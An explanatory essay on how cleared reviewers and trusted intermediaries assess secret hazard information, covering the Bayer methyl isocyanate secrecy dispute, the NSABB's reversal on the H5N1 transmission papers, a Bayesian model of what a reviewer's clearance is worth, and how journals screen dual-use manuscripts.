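# Cleared reviewers and trusted intermediaries for assessing secret hazard information

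## Why are some hazards kept secret, and what can a reviewer with access add?

Some information about hazards is kept secret, either because publishing it could help someone do harm or because a government or company prefers to keep it private. Everyone else then depends on the few outsiders who are allowed to examine the material and report a judgment on it. For example, a board of scientists may read unpublished papers on the H5N1 bird-flu virus, or a government institute may test an AI model before the developer releases it. A cleared reviewer is an outsider with permission to see such material, with or without a formal government clearance. A trusted intermediary is a person or body that passes a judgment on to people without access. Often one person is both. How far the public should rely on the judgment depends partly on why the information is secret.

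### Information hazards and the reasons for withholding

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The term doesn't cover false information, although that can also cause harm.

Bostrom classifies these hazards partly by the kind of information disclosed. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, a capable physicist who learns that a fission reaction can drive a bomb can work out the rest. An attention hazard arises even when the facts are already published. An adversary has a huge number of possible ways to do damage, and anyone who points out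 the potent ones shortens the search.

Redaction, the removal of specific passages before wider release, can deal with a data hazard because the dangerous part is in identifiable lines. It does little against an idea hazard if the paper's title already reveals the idea. A reviewer who announces that a paper is too dangerous to print may create an attention hazard. As Bostrom notes, an adversary who discovers an attempt at concealment may infer that the idea is valuable and invest more in it.

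The definition doesn't specify who is harmed. Bostrom accepts that when the police learn where a criminal is hiding, that is an information hazard from the criminal's point of view. He also lists enemy hazards (a military rival grows stronger), intellectual property hazards (another firm obtains a company's know-how) and embarrassment hazards (the disclosure hurts someone's reputation). A company's internal data may therefore meet the definition of an information hazard even if keeping it secret protects only the company.

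Distinguishing three reasons for withholding information helps in judging a review. The first is danger of misuse, where a reader could use the information to injure third parties. The second is state secrecy, where a government judges that disclosure would damage national security. The third is commercial confidentiality, which protects a firm from its competitors and sometimes from its critics. Only danger of misuse directly concerns public safety. It is also the hardest reason to dispute, so the holder (the government, laboratory or company that controls the information) always has an incentive to cite it.

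Commercial and safety reasons for secrecy can be hard to separate, as OpenAI's 2023 release of the language model GPT-4 shows. The company's technical report cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons for omitting the model's size, hardware and training data (quoted on downes.ca). The passage did not show how much weight each reason carried. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the reason was primarily competition.

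### Clearance, need to know and restricted information

State secrecy has the most formal rules. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), US officials may classify information only if they can identify or describe the damage to national security that they expect from its disclosure. The level is Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The eligible subjects include weapons of mass destruction and the vulnerabilities of infrastructure, where the secret information is largely the same as the information that would be dangerous if misused. They also include foreign relations and intelligence sources, where secrecy may have nothing to do with the danger of misuse. A classified file on a pathogen could be secret because it describes a weapon or because it would expose an informant.

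The same order forbids officials to classify anything in order to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition, presumably because some are tempted to. The ban is hard to enforce because officials must mark each document with a concise reason for its classification, but outsiders cannot read the document. People with authorized access may challenge a classification and appeal to an interagency panel. Outsiders may request declassification and appeal a refusal, but they have to argue without having seen the text, and an agency may decline to confirm that a record exists if its existence is itself classified.

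A person can have access to classified information only if an agency finds them eligible, they sign a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know. The eligibility finding, usually called a security clearance, rests on a background investigation required by a separate executive order, the White House's *Access to Classified Information*. Need to know is a narrower determination, made within the executive branch, that the person requires specific information to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function.

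A clearance alone does not entitle a reviewer to see any particular file. According to a government briefing pamphlet on the document site The Black Vault, the person who has the information must confirm a requester's identity, clearance and need to know. The branch of government under review therefore decides whether an outside reviewer is eligible and then, item by item, what she needs. Agencies may waive the need-to-know condition for historians and for some former senior officials, but the order has no such waiver for people who assess hazards. In an emergency that threatens life, an agency head may disclose classified information to people who would otherwise be ineligible.

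A large body of information is unclassified but still restricted. Until November 2010, agencies used more than 100 different markings for it, according to the Federal Register's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016). A single program has since replaced them. Under the current rule in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, an agency may restrict unclassified information only where a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits it. This limits officials' ability to invent their own restrictions, but it does not stop a private company from claiming more protection under an existing law than the law was meant to give.

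The same information can also fall into more than one category. According to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), an executive order of June 2026 created a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and deciding which count as "covered frontier models". A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The results of these tests could help an attacker and interest a competitor, and they are now also a state secret.

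### How a business reason can pass as a security reason

The clearest documented case of mixed motives for secrecy involves the Bayer CropScience chemical plant in Institute, West Virginia. On August 28, 2008, a tank exploded there and killed two employees. Another tank, about 80 feet away, could hold nearly 40,000 pounds of methyl isocyanate (MIC), the chemical that killed some 4,000 people at Bhopal, India, in 1984. These figures come from opening statements in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing transcript, *Secrecy in the Response to Bayer's Chemical Plant Explosion* (2009). By then, the plant was the only site in the United States that produced and stored MIC in large amounts.

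The Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, asked the company in January 2009 how much MIC it kept and whether it could use another process. According to the chief executive's testimony to Congress, *Statement of William B. Buckner*, some managers thought a 2002 maritime security law would let them refuse to answer. About a week later they concluded that they could not withhold the information from the board, but that the law might stop the board from discussing it in public.

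The board's chairman, John Bresland, told The Washington Times (2009) that Bayer had stamped about 2,000 pages with the law's label, "sensitive security information", and that no company had cited the law in a board investigation before. Bayer's lawyers had advised that use of the label "should be liberal", according to Representative Bart Stupak, who chaired the hearing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy Shuts Down Briefing on 2008 Chem Accident* reported that the board canceled a public briefing planned for March 19 while it evaluated Bayer's claim. Buckner denied that Bayer had asked for the cancellation and quoted a board official who agreed.

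Buckner openly listed the company's motives as "legitimate security concerns" and a wish to limit bad publicity and avoid public pressure to store less MIC. He conceded that the company had acted partly to prevent a debate over how much MIC it stored. The security concern was real, since a tank of MIC is an obvious target and a public description of its defenses could help an attacker. Buckner added that secrecy would also have constrained the company, which could not have described its protective measures in its own defense. But a security concern that was valid for a few documents had become a reason for restricting thousands of pages.

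It is hard to say how common this is. The Federation of American Scientists (2009), which campaigns against excessive government secrecy, considered the company's instinct ordinary, though it found Buckner's candor unusual. Bostrom observes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and he quotes Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that many insiders get their power mainly from access to classified material. Neither gives a count of cases. The Bayer facts came out because congressional staff went through more than 200,000 pages of documents, as well as audio and video recordings, and few claims of secrecy get that much scrutiny.

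### Holder, reviewer and public

Any outside assessment of a secret hazard involves a holder, a reviewer and the public. In the Kanawha Valley, these were Bayer, the safety board and the residents. The holder has the information and usually some stake in the verdict. The reviewer sees some or all of the information. The public sees only what the reviewer is allowed to pass on, often as a public summary, which is a version of the findings for people without access. The reviewer can tell the public that the holder is hiding an embarrassment, or vouch for safety measures that the holder cannot safely describe.

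Whether she does either well depends on four things.

**Competence** is the ability to recognize the danger in the material, and it has to match the question being asked. The safety board knew chemical accidents, but Representative Walden told the hearing that neither the board nor the Coast Guard, which ruled on the security labels, was familiar with how the rules applied to chemical plants. He said this was partly why both at first had to take the company's assertions at face value.

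**Independence** means that the reviewer loses nothing by reporting an unwelcome finding. Congress had set up the board as a separate agency with its own investigative powers. Even an honest consultant paid by the plant would have had something to lose.

Access includes physical evidence as well as documents. According to Buckner, Bayer gave the board its sensitive information on MIC. But according to Stupak, the company had removed and destroyed the blast blanket that shielded the MIC tank, and the video cameras facing the site were not connected to their recording unit that night.

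The Bayer dispute ended up being about **freedom to report**. The board had the documents but could not be sure it was allowed to discuss them. The Coast Guard eventually reviewed the board's presentation, and according to Buckner, the two agencies settled their differences before a public meeting on April 23.

### What a favorable review should do to a belief

A simple rule ties these conditions to what the public ought to believe. Suppose a reviewer examines a secret project and clears it, meaning that she reports no serious danger. Then:

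odds of danger after clearance = prior odds × P(cleared if dangerous) / P(cleared if safe)

The rule is Bayes' theorem in odds form. The prior odds are the odds of danger a person assigned before the review, so a 20 percent chance of danger is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. P(cleared if dangerous) is the share of dangerous projects that this reviewer would clear, and P(cleared if safe) is the share of safe projects that she would clear. The ratio of the first share to the second determines how much her approval should change the odds. If she clears dangerous and safe projects equally often, the ratio is 1 and her approval should not change anyone's estimate.

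In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 secret projects are dangerous, so the prior risk is 20 percent. A careful reviewer clears 10 percent of the dangerous projects and 90 percent of the safe ones, or 20 dangerous and 720 safe projects. The risk that a cleared project is dangerous falls to 20 in 740, or about 2.7 percent. A lenient reviewer clears 80 percent of the dangerous projects and 95 percent of the safe ones, or 160 dangerous and 760 safe projects. With this reviewer, the risk is still about 17 percent.

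A reviewer's freedom to report also affects these numbers, because the public reacts to the verdict it hears. Suppose the holder edits the careful reviewer's summaries, and half of her objections then read like approvals. Now 110 of the 200 dangerous projects appear cleared, along with 760 of the safe ones.

| Invented reviewer | Dangerous projects that appear cleared | Safe projects that appear cleared | Risk after a clearance | Risk after an objection |
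|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10% | 90% | 2.7% | 69% |
| Lenient | 80% | 95% | 17% | 50% |
| Careful, with edited summaries | 55% | 95% | 13% | 69% |

The editing removes most of the value of a good review, even though the reviewer works as carefully as before. The last column shows that an objection from the lenient reviewer raises the estimated risk from 20 to 50 percent, because she rarely objects to anything safe. This applies only if the public hears the objection. What the public should infer from silence is a separate problem.

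Poor competence and narrow access make a review less informative mainly by raising the share of dangerous projects that get cleared. A reviewer who depends on the holder may clear nearly everything, which pushes the ratio toward 1. The remaining risk also depends on the prior. Someone who began at 60 percent would still put the risk at about 14 percent after the careful reviewer's clearance, so two people with different priors can accept the same review and still reasonably disagree.

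But outsiders seldom know the two shares. To estimate them, they would have to compare a reviewer's past verdicts with what later happened, and when projects stay secret, the outcomes often do too. Outsiders must instead judge the reviewer herself, and telling a good virologist from one who is merely confident requires some knowledge of virology. Two federal agencies had to take Bayer's claims at face value for a time, and residents of Institute had even less information. Appointing a second expert to check the first does not remove the problem, because he also needs the holder's permission to look, and the public must then judge him.

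The public wants reviewers who are both independent and competent, but the same person doesn't always have both qualities. Bostrom points out that scholars tend to favor their own field and suggests bringing less prejudiced outsiders into decisions about which research to promote, but outsiders are least able to spot a technical danger in the field. To assess a reviewer's independence, a layperson can find out who picked her, who pays her, and whether she has ever ruled against the holder that gave her access. But the layperson mostly has to take another expert's word for her competence.

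## How did the US biosecurity board judge the unpublished H5N1 papers?

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is a committee of outside experts that advises the US government on biological research open to misuse. In November 2011 it recommended withholding the key details of two unpublished projects on the H5N1 bird-flu virus. After reviewing the same projects again, it recommended in March 2012 that both papers be published. Outsiders know an unusual amount about how this happened because one member's complaint leaked and the acting chair then testified to the Senate.

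### The two papers and the first review

H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections had died. It did not spread easily from person to person, and flu researchers wanted to know whether it ever could. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, paid for several projects to find out. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led another at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo. Both teams made viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier worked with H5N1, while Kawaoka used a hybrid of H5N1 and a milder flu virus.

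This was dual-use research of concern, meaning life-science research with legitimate aims whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. A panel that NIH convened in 2006 to set priorities for bird-flu research had asked for experiments of this kind. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, recalled that it paid close attention to laboratory safety but that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface". His account is in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a reconstruction first published by Nature in May 2012.

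On October 12, 2011, eight members of the board began receiving the manuscripts by courier, with instructions to protect the information and destroy it after review. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review, along with two dozen non-voting members and advisers. Over five and a half weeks they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. According to Scientific American, Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, at first disliked redaction and thought it a slippery slope, but the data and expert analysis convinced him that others could repeat the work too easily.

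On November 21 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods and data that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never recommended such a restriction before. In 2005 it had cleared two papers on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus for full publication, a decision that Paul Keim, the acting chair, later partly regretted. In *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (2012), Keim told the Senate that the members were unanimous against full publication in November but split over publishing redacted versions. He did not give the vote count or say what the minority preferred.

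The advice was not binding. The Department of Health and Human Services accepted it in December and passed it to the authors and the journals, Science and Nature, which held the papers back.

In January the board's members explained their reasoning in an article in *Science*, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They judged that the potential harm of full publication was unusually large and exceeded the benefits. But they wanted the basic finding made public so that governments could prepare for a natural virus that spread among people. In Bostrom's terms, they treated the details as a data hazard and accepted the risk of spreading the idea.

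### Why the restricted-access plan failed

The plan was to redact the papers but give the full data to scientists and health officials with a legitimate need. In December the government announced that it was working on a secure way to share the data.

The government had no system for doing this. John Holdren, the White House science adviser, told Representative Jim Sensenbrenner that it had not needed one until the board made its unprecedented recommendation. The government then ran into "serious legal and procedural hurdles" that it could not overcome in time for the two papers. Sensenbrenner answered that the government should prepare for threats before they occur. Pandemic Information News' *White House Responds to Congressman's Questions About H5N1 Flu Papers* (2012) reports both men's remarks.

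In 2007 the board had recommended that the government develop strategies for communicating sensitive research, including restricted publication. According to Scientific American, the government largely ignored the advice because scientists resisted cumbersome new practices. When the two finished H5N1 papers arrived, officials had to devise a system of international access in a few months.

The World Health Organization (WHO) met in Geneva on February 16 and 17, 2012, to look for a workable way to publish redacted papers and share the full details only with approved recipients. The 22 participants included people directly involved in the research and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted papers under strict security. According to the WHO report, reprinted by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, the participants asked who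 would qualify for access, which organization would decide, and how it could deliver the data securely. They also doubted that laboratories in many countries could keep the details confidential. They concluded that redaction was not viable for these papers, given the urgent public-health need for the information, but that the world might need such a system later.

Some participants added that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the redactions removed, because the research methods were not new. If so, even a perfect distribution system would have protected little. This claim is also hard to reconcile with the board's view in November that the details would help someone repeat the experiments. The two views may both have been right, since a leading flu laboratory could fill gaps that would stop a less skilled group. In that case, redaction would have delayed some adversaries without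 hindering others.

Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told the board in March that export-control rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective release quickly. Export controls can restrict sending sensitive technical data abroad, and a freedom-of-information law could require a foreign health agency to disclose what it had received. Fouchier's work was also subject to Dutch law, and the Dutch government was conducting its own review.

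The proposal to redact the papers also did diplomatic harm. In 2011, after years of negotiation, the WHO's member states had agreed to share flu viruses and the benefits of studying them. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, saw the proposal as an attempt to withhold the research. Some of these countries supply the virus samples that flu researchers depend on.

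Keim said afterward that everyone had disliked redaction: the investigators, the people who would not get the data, and the government, which could not work out how to do it. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, thought NIH should never have funded the research. But he told Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that "information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified," and he believed the remaining details would probably leak anyway.

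### What was new in March

The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, on the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland, to assess revised versions of the papers in light of additional evidence. Members had two hours to read the manuscripts in silence while about 60 officials, administrators and non-voting members looked on. They then heard presentations and questioned Fouchier for about two hours.

| New material | Who supplied it | What the public learned that spring |
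|---|---|---|
| Revised manuscripts | Fouchier and Kawaoka | The main clarifications, then Kawaoka's full paper in May |
| Unpublished epidemiological data | Public-health and research groups abroad | That the data existed and bore on flu surveillance |
| Influenza experts' presentations | Mainly the two authors and a collaborator | The general arguments for publication |
| Classified briefing | The National Intelligence Council and the National Counterterrorism Center | The impression it left on many members |

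The most important clarification was that Fouchier's virus was not highly lethal to ferrets that caught it through the air, as many people had believed it was. Amy Patterson, the NIH official to whom the board reported, told an NIH advisory committee this in *Dual Use Research of Concern* (Patterson, 2012).

The clarification reassured some experts more than others. Thomas Inglesby, a physician who directed a biosecurity center at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, pointed out that the virus still killed ferrets that received it directly, as natural H5N1 did. He had seen no public evidence that it would be milder in people. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist on the board who saw the unpublished material, told Scientific American that no new data had convinced him that the virus was less dangerous than its parent strains.

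According to Keim, the classified briefing left many board members with the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, and that refusing to publish would probably have undesirable political consequences. When a senator asked what those consequences were, Keim cited fragile international agreements on flu research.

On the first day of the meeting, the government also released a new policy requiring federal agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for potential misuse. Board members could now expect officials to catch the next such project earlier, though the policy included no new information about the two viruses.

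### The votes and the missing option

The board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12-6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's. The 660 CityNews report *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* wrongly gives the second vote as 18 to six; 18 members voted in total.

Keim said the votes differed because Kawaoka had worked with a milder virus, which limited the danger if something went wrong. Both laboratories had met or exceeded the safety standards, so carelessness did not explain the difference.

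In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the revised papers did not appear to enable misuse in the near term. The viruses described did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The majority also thought the data might improve the monitoring of wild viruses for worrying changes, and that withholding the data could damage international cooperation against pandemics.

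The six dissenters disagreed on the central point, judging that Fouchier's paper would immediately and directly enable misuse because his viruses appeared to spread through the air and to be as harmful as the original strain. They accepted that the data might be useful but doubted that surveillance programs could do much with them soon. They also worried that focusing on laboratory-made mutations might distract from more important ones in nature. All 18 voting members had the same manuscript, so unequal access cannot explain the disagreement.

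The 12 votes in favor were conditional. The board recommended communicating Fouchier's results "but not as currently written", and asked for scientific clarifications that it did not describe in public. It also wanted certain additional information kept out of the paper because someone could conceivably misuse it. The short statement that NSABB (2012) issued at the end of the meeting included none of these conditions, so for about two weeks the public knew about the vote but not the conditions.

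Members also had fewer options than in November. Officials had effectively ruled out restricted access, so the board could recommend only full publication or none. This makes the reversal harder to interpret, because a member could have switched sides without changing her mind about the virus. If she thought full publication carried a moderate risk, in November she could prefer redaction, which would warn the world and keep the details from most people. In March her only alternative to full publication was to suppress useful research altogether.

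There is some evidence that members thought this way. Keim and several others told Scientific American that they would still have preferred publication with controlled access to certain data. The whole board, including the dissenters, called for a system to share sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate need for them. Its report predicted that results too dangerous to distribute widely would probably emerge "in the very near future". At least some of the majority were choosing the less bad of two options, though the public could read their vote as a finding that the papers were safe.

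### Osterholm's letter and NIH's reply

Michael Osterholm, who directed an infectious-disease research center at the University of Minnesota, voted for Kawaoka's paper and against Fouchier's. On April 12 he sent Patterson a six-page letter, copied to the rest of the board, and within days someone leaked it to the news staffs of Science and Nature. The fullest accounts of the letter and NIH's reply come from CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's center publishes.

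Osterholm charged that NIH had designed the agenda and list of speakers "to produce the outcome that occurred", according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). He said he was not suggesting a sinister motive, but he believed officials wanted a way out of a difficult situation more than a careful comparison of risks and benefits.

Osterholm's specific complaints were easier to test than the general charge. He said the board had heard no disinterested specialist on how easily other laboratories could repeat the work. The experts who addressed the question did similar research and had a stake in the decision. Nobody from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization or the World Organisation for Animal Health, which monitor H5N1 in animals, had spoken about the supposed benefits for surveillance. Extracts in Pandemic Information News' *Osterholm's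 Letter to the National Institute of Health* (2012) show that he had asked officials at both organizations, who generally responded that the data would not fundamentally change practice in most affected countries without major new resources.

Osterholm had worked on biosecurity for the health department for 20 years, according to Maher in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, and he also called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete and useless he had ever heard. It left out attacks on livestock and careless or rogue scientists who might repeat the experiments in unsafe laboratories.

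Finally, Osterholm warned that the board had only postponed the problem. Fouchier had told the meeting about another result, not in the manuscript, and Osterholm expected it to raise the same issues when Fouchier tried to publish it. This may be the additional information that the board wanted left out of the paper, but Osterholm declined to confirm that when CIDRAP News asked him (*NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, 2012).

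Patterson replied on April 25. NIH at first refused to give journalists her letter, but released it in May after providing it to Congress. She denied any attempt to steer the board and wrote that NIH had no "right answer" in mind. She had sent members a draft agenda on March 21, and her office could find no comment on it from Osterholm. As for the missing specialist, she wrote that NIH chose the board's members for their own expertise and impartiality, and that they had discussed the ease of misuse at length. A US Department of Agriculture official and a senior WHO official had represented expertise in H5N1 surveillance. She could not discuss the contents of the security briefing, but many members had told her they found it "thorough and helpful", according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012).

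The two letters contradict each other on one matter of fact. Osterholm wrote that he had personally tried to have senior flu researchers from outside this line of work represented at the meeting. Patterson wrote that NIH had received no suggestions from him. Osterholm might have raised it informally or with someone else, but outsiders have no record that would settle the point.

### How the two accounts fit the board's reasons

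Keim conceded at a hearing on April 26 that Osterholm was largely right about the speakers, as recorded in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Biological Security* (2012). The main briefers were the investigators, who wanted their work published, and the third briefer was a researcher who collaborated with both teams. Keim did not think this had misled the board, because scientists routinely examine other people's data critically and members had ample time to ask hard questions.

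That defense is stronger for some of the board's reasons than for others. A microbiologist can read a manuscript and judge whether the ferret data support the claims, and the authors are the obvious people to question. But the majority also relied on benefits to surveillance, which depend on what animal-health agencies do in the field. The authors had no special authority on this and had an interest in the answer. The board was cautious, writing only that the data "may" help and that researchers still had to validate the idea. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) accepted the advice and wrote of the information's "clear value" to public-health preparedness. He gave the 12-6 vote but not the dissenters' reasons.

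Inglesby, who had no vote, independently supported the doubts about surveillance. He told the senators that health agencies did not widely collect genetic data on bird-flu mutations and analyzed very few samples in real time. Even if they spotted a worrying mutation, the response would still be to cull the infected flocks. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, answered that basic research often pays off slowly. His answer is a fair defense of the research but a weaker reason to publish every detail right away.

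Patterson's point about the members' own expertise is only partly convincing. Keim described the board as outside the small community of flu researchers, which he considered a strength because it made members independent. But it also meant they needed specialists to tell them how hard the work was to repeat, and the specialists they heard had a stake in the outcome. One disinterested flu virologist would have helped on the question that divided the board 12-6.

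The most important factor missing from the board's published reasons seems to be the classified briefing. The board's report mentions the briefing as part of the assignment but does not list it among the reasons for the decision. Keim told the senators that it greatly affected members' deliberations and the result. He said most members were academic scientists who "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith". They were briefed at the Secret level and told that the supporting information was classified higher, so they could not examine the data or the assumptions.

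The reviewers were allowed to hear a conclusion on this question but, like the public, could not check it. Fauci told the senators that he trusted the intelligence agencies to tell the board what it needed to know. Osterholm, who heard the same briefing, thought it had left out some of the most likely ways for things to go wrong. Other members' favorable comments do not settle the matter because, by Keim's account, they could not examine the basis for the assessment either.

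None of this proves that NIH set out to get a particular result. Six members voted against the result and the majority attached conditions, which is hard to reconcile with NIH fully controlling the meeting. Osterholm's vote for Kawaoka's paper also suggests that the case for publishing it was strong. But Patterson's reply deals mainly with intent, and an agenda can favor one side without anyone planning it. NIH had funded the research, managed the board and drawn up the agenda. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who favored publishing both papers, admitted that he had considered the risk of offending NIH as a funder, though he said he followed his conscience. Fauci called the idea of retaliation "preposterous".

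### What outsiders could check

On March 30 the public had only the short statement and the results of the two votes. The board cited new evidence that understanding specific mutations might improve surveillance but did not elaborate on it, as CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) noted the same day. The fuller report appeared in mid-April and gave both sides' reasons, which is more than many advisory bodies publish. It did not list individual votes. Osterholm, Relman and Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge, disclosed their dissents, while Keim declined to reveal his vote.

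Outsiders could therefore check whether the board's reasoning was coherent and whether its critics had identified real gaps. They could also ask animal-health officials about surveillance, as Osterholm had done, but they could not check the claim that decided the vote, because that required reading Fouchier's manuscript. Most of what they learned about the briefing's influence and the choice of speakers came from a leak and a Senate hearing, neither of which was part of the board's procedure.

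Nature published Kawaoka's paper online on May 2, and Science later published Fouchier's. Any virologist could then examine the methods and judge whether the ferret experiments supported the claims about spread and severity. Outside specialists could also debate the question behind the board's 12-to-6 split, but access alone was unlikely to settle it, since the 18 members had disagreed after reading the same text. People could also test the promised benefits by checking whether surveillance programs used the mutations.

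Readers could not tell from the published papers how much the authors had changed since the drafts of October 2011, or what they had left out at the board's request. The intelligence assessment stayed classified. The absence of an attack does not show that the majority judged the risk correctly, because a disaster with a small chance of happening usually does not happen.

Outsiders got even this much only because the board voted to publish. If the six dissenters had won, Fouchier's paper might have stayed unpublished, and outsiders could not have tested whether it was as dangerous as the dissenters believed.

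## Can journals and their referees judge a hazard in confidence?

The H5N1 papers went to a federal board, but few papers on dangerous biology do. Usually only a journal's editors and referees judge the hazard before publication. Referees are outside specialists who read a manuscript in confidence and advise on whether to print it. They are well placed to judge whether an experiment supports its conclusions. But whether the paper would help someone do harm can depend on facts that neither the author nor the referee knows, such as how dairies treat milk or how well a stockpiled drug works.

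### The editors' statement of 2003

After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, scientists and politicians asked whether journals might be helping terrorists. In January 2003 the National Academy of Sciences, a private institution that advises the US government, held a workshop on the question. Editors, scientists and officials met the next day and produced the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). The signatories included the editors of Science, Nature and PNAS. PNAS, the academy's journal, printed the statement under the title *Uncensored exchange of scientific results* (2003).

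The group promised to deal responsibly with papers that raised security concerns. If an editor concluded that the potential harm of publication outweighed the potential benefit to society, the paper should "be modified, or not be published". Nearly everyone at the meeting agreed that some information was too risky to print, but admitted they could not yet define it. The statement also committed journals to printing enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work. The two commitments conflict when the method itself is dangerous, and the statement left each editor to choose between them.

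The statement was also vague about who should hear of a decision. Journals would notify readers and authors of new review procedures, but they did not promise to announce individual refusals or to inform a government. An author could still present a refused paper at a meeting or post it online. The microbiologist Stanley Falkow (2003) objected in the title of a PNAS editorial that the statement "fails to provide necessary guidelines".

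### How a journal screens a manuscript

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which publishes 16 journals, has one of the more developed procedures, which Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023) describe in *Biorisk Management Case Study*. Software searches each manuscript for worrying phrases and for pathogens and toxins on the federal government's list of dangerous agents. People also review the manuscript using a set of questions about possible misuse, and authors can raise a concern in the cover letter.

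A flagged manuscript goes to the editor-in-chief, who may refer it to a committee that includes current and former members of NSABB. The editor can then publish the paper unchanged, ask for changes, add an editorial, remove passages or reject it. The committee has experience that few journals could find elsewhere. But some of its members also advise the government, so its opinion may not be fully independent of NSABB's.

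Gordon and colleagues report that ASM's journals have never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, though they have published some with editorials. That record is hard to interpret without knowing how many manuscripts the journals flagged and how many the authors changed on request. A careful committee might never need to refuse a manuscript if very dangerous submissions are rare, but a committee that approved everything would have the same record. Once a paper is published, though, every specialist in the field can read it and disagree with the committee's decision, which a classified review doesn't allow.

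Few journals, if any, publish regular counts of the manuscripts they screen, flag, change and reject. The nearest substitute is a survey by David Resnik and colleagues at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, which *One Study, Two Paths* summarized in 2012. They wrote to 400 life-science journals, and 155 replied. About 12 of those (7.7 percent) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and about nine (5.8 percent) had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. The second figure may be too low, since one editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term. The survey is old, but *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* reported in 2021 that most journals still had no written policy.

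Some large publishers now have explicit rules. In its policy on dual-use research, Springer tells authors to disclose whether regulations on such research cover their study and, if so, which authority approved it. Editors decline a paper if the risk of misuse outweighs the benefits, and they may correct, retract or remove a published one. Removal is a weak remedy for an information hazard because readers may have kept copies.

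*A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, a 2018 analysis, reports that editors have almost always printed the full text of papers on enhanced viruses, and have usually asked for more detail on laboratory safety. A 1985 presidential directive encourages them to publish in full, because it requires fundamental research to be either open or classified. Journals also see the work late, when the researchers have finished the experiment and may have told colleagues about it. The American Society for Microbiology argued in its 2023 *ASM Responds to White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* that someone should flag risky research well before publication.

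Three disputed papers show how differently a restriction can work.

| | Toxin in the milk supply (2005) | "Type H" botulinum toxin (2013) | Gaps in DNA screening (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | PNAS and the academy, after a government request | The journal's editors, at the author's request | The authors, in partnership with a nonprofit |
| What they held back | The whole paper | The gene sequence | Some data and methods |
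| For how long | About four weeks | About 14 months | Ten months of private repairs, then controlled access |
| What happened to the hazard claim | A later laboratory test weakened it | An existing antitoxin worked | Screening companies that took part helped develop a fix |

### The milk paper

Lawrence Wein, a Stanford business professor, and his graduate student Yifan Liu modeled what would happen if a terrorist put botulinum toxin into the US milk supply. *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) reported that PNAS gave their paper the special security review it had promised in 2003. The reviewers had the full paper, and the journal accepted it in late May 2005. Then Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services, called the paper a "road map for terrorists" and asked PNAS to hold it back.

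The department had already had a chance to object. According to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*, Wein said he had discussed the work with federal officials the previous fall and then sent the paper to a department official who asked for it. When he heard nothing, he assumed there was no problem.

Academy and government officials met to discuss the paper, and the academy learned that processors had improved pasteurization since 2001, so the country might be safer than the paper estimated. Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, concluded that an attacker would learn nothing important from the paper that was not already online. In his editorial *Modeling attacks on the food supply*, Alberts (2005) defended publication, arguing that public attention could help the government get the industry to follow its voluntary guidelines. PNAS published the paper on June 28 "as originally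 accepted", according to McCook's *PNAS publishes bioterror paper, after all*.

The department still objected. Its spokesman pointed out that the department, not the academy, would have to deal with the consequences of an attack. That is a reasonable complaint about any journal's decision, but an agency that would be blamed for an attack also has a reason to be too cautious.

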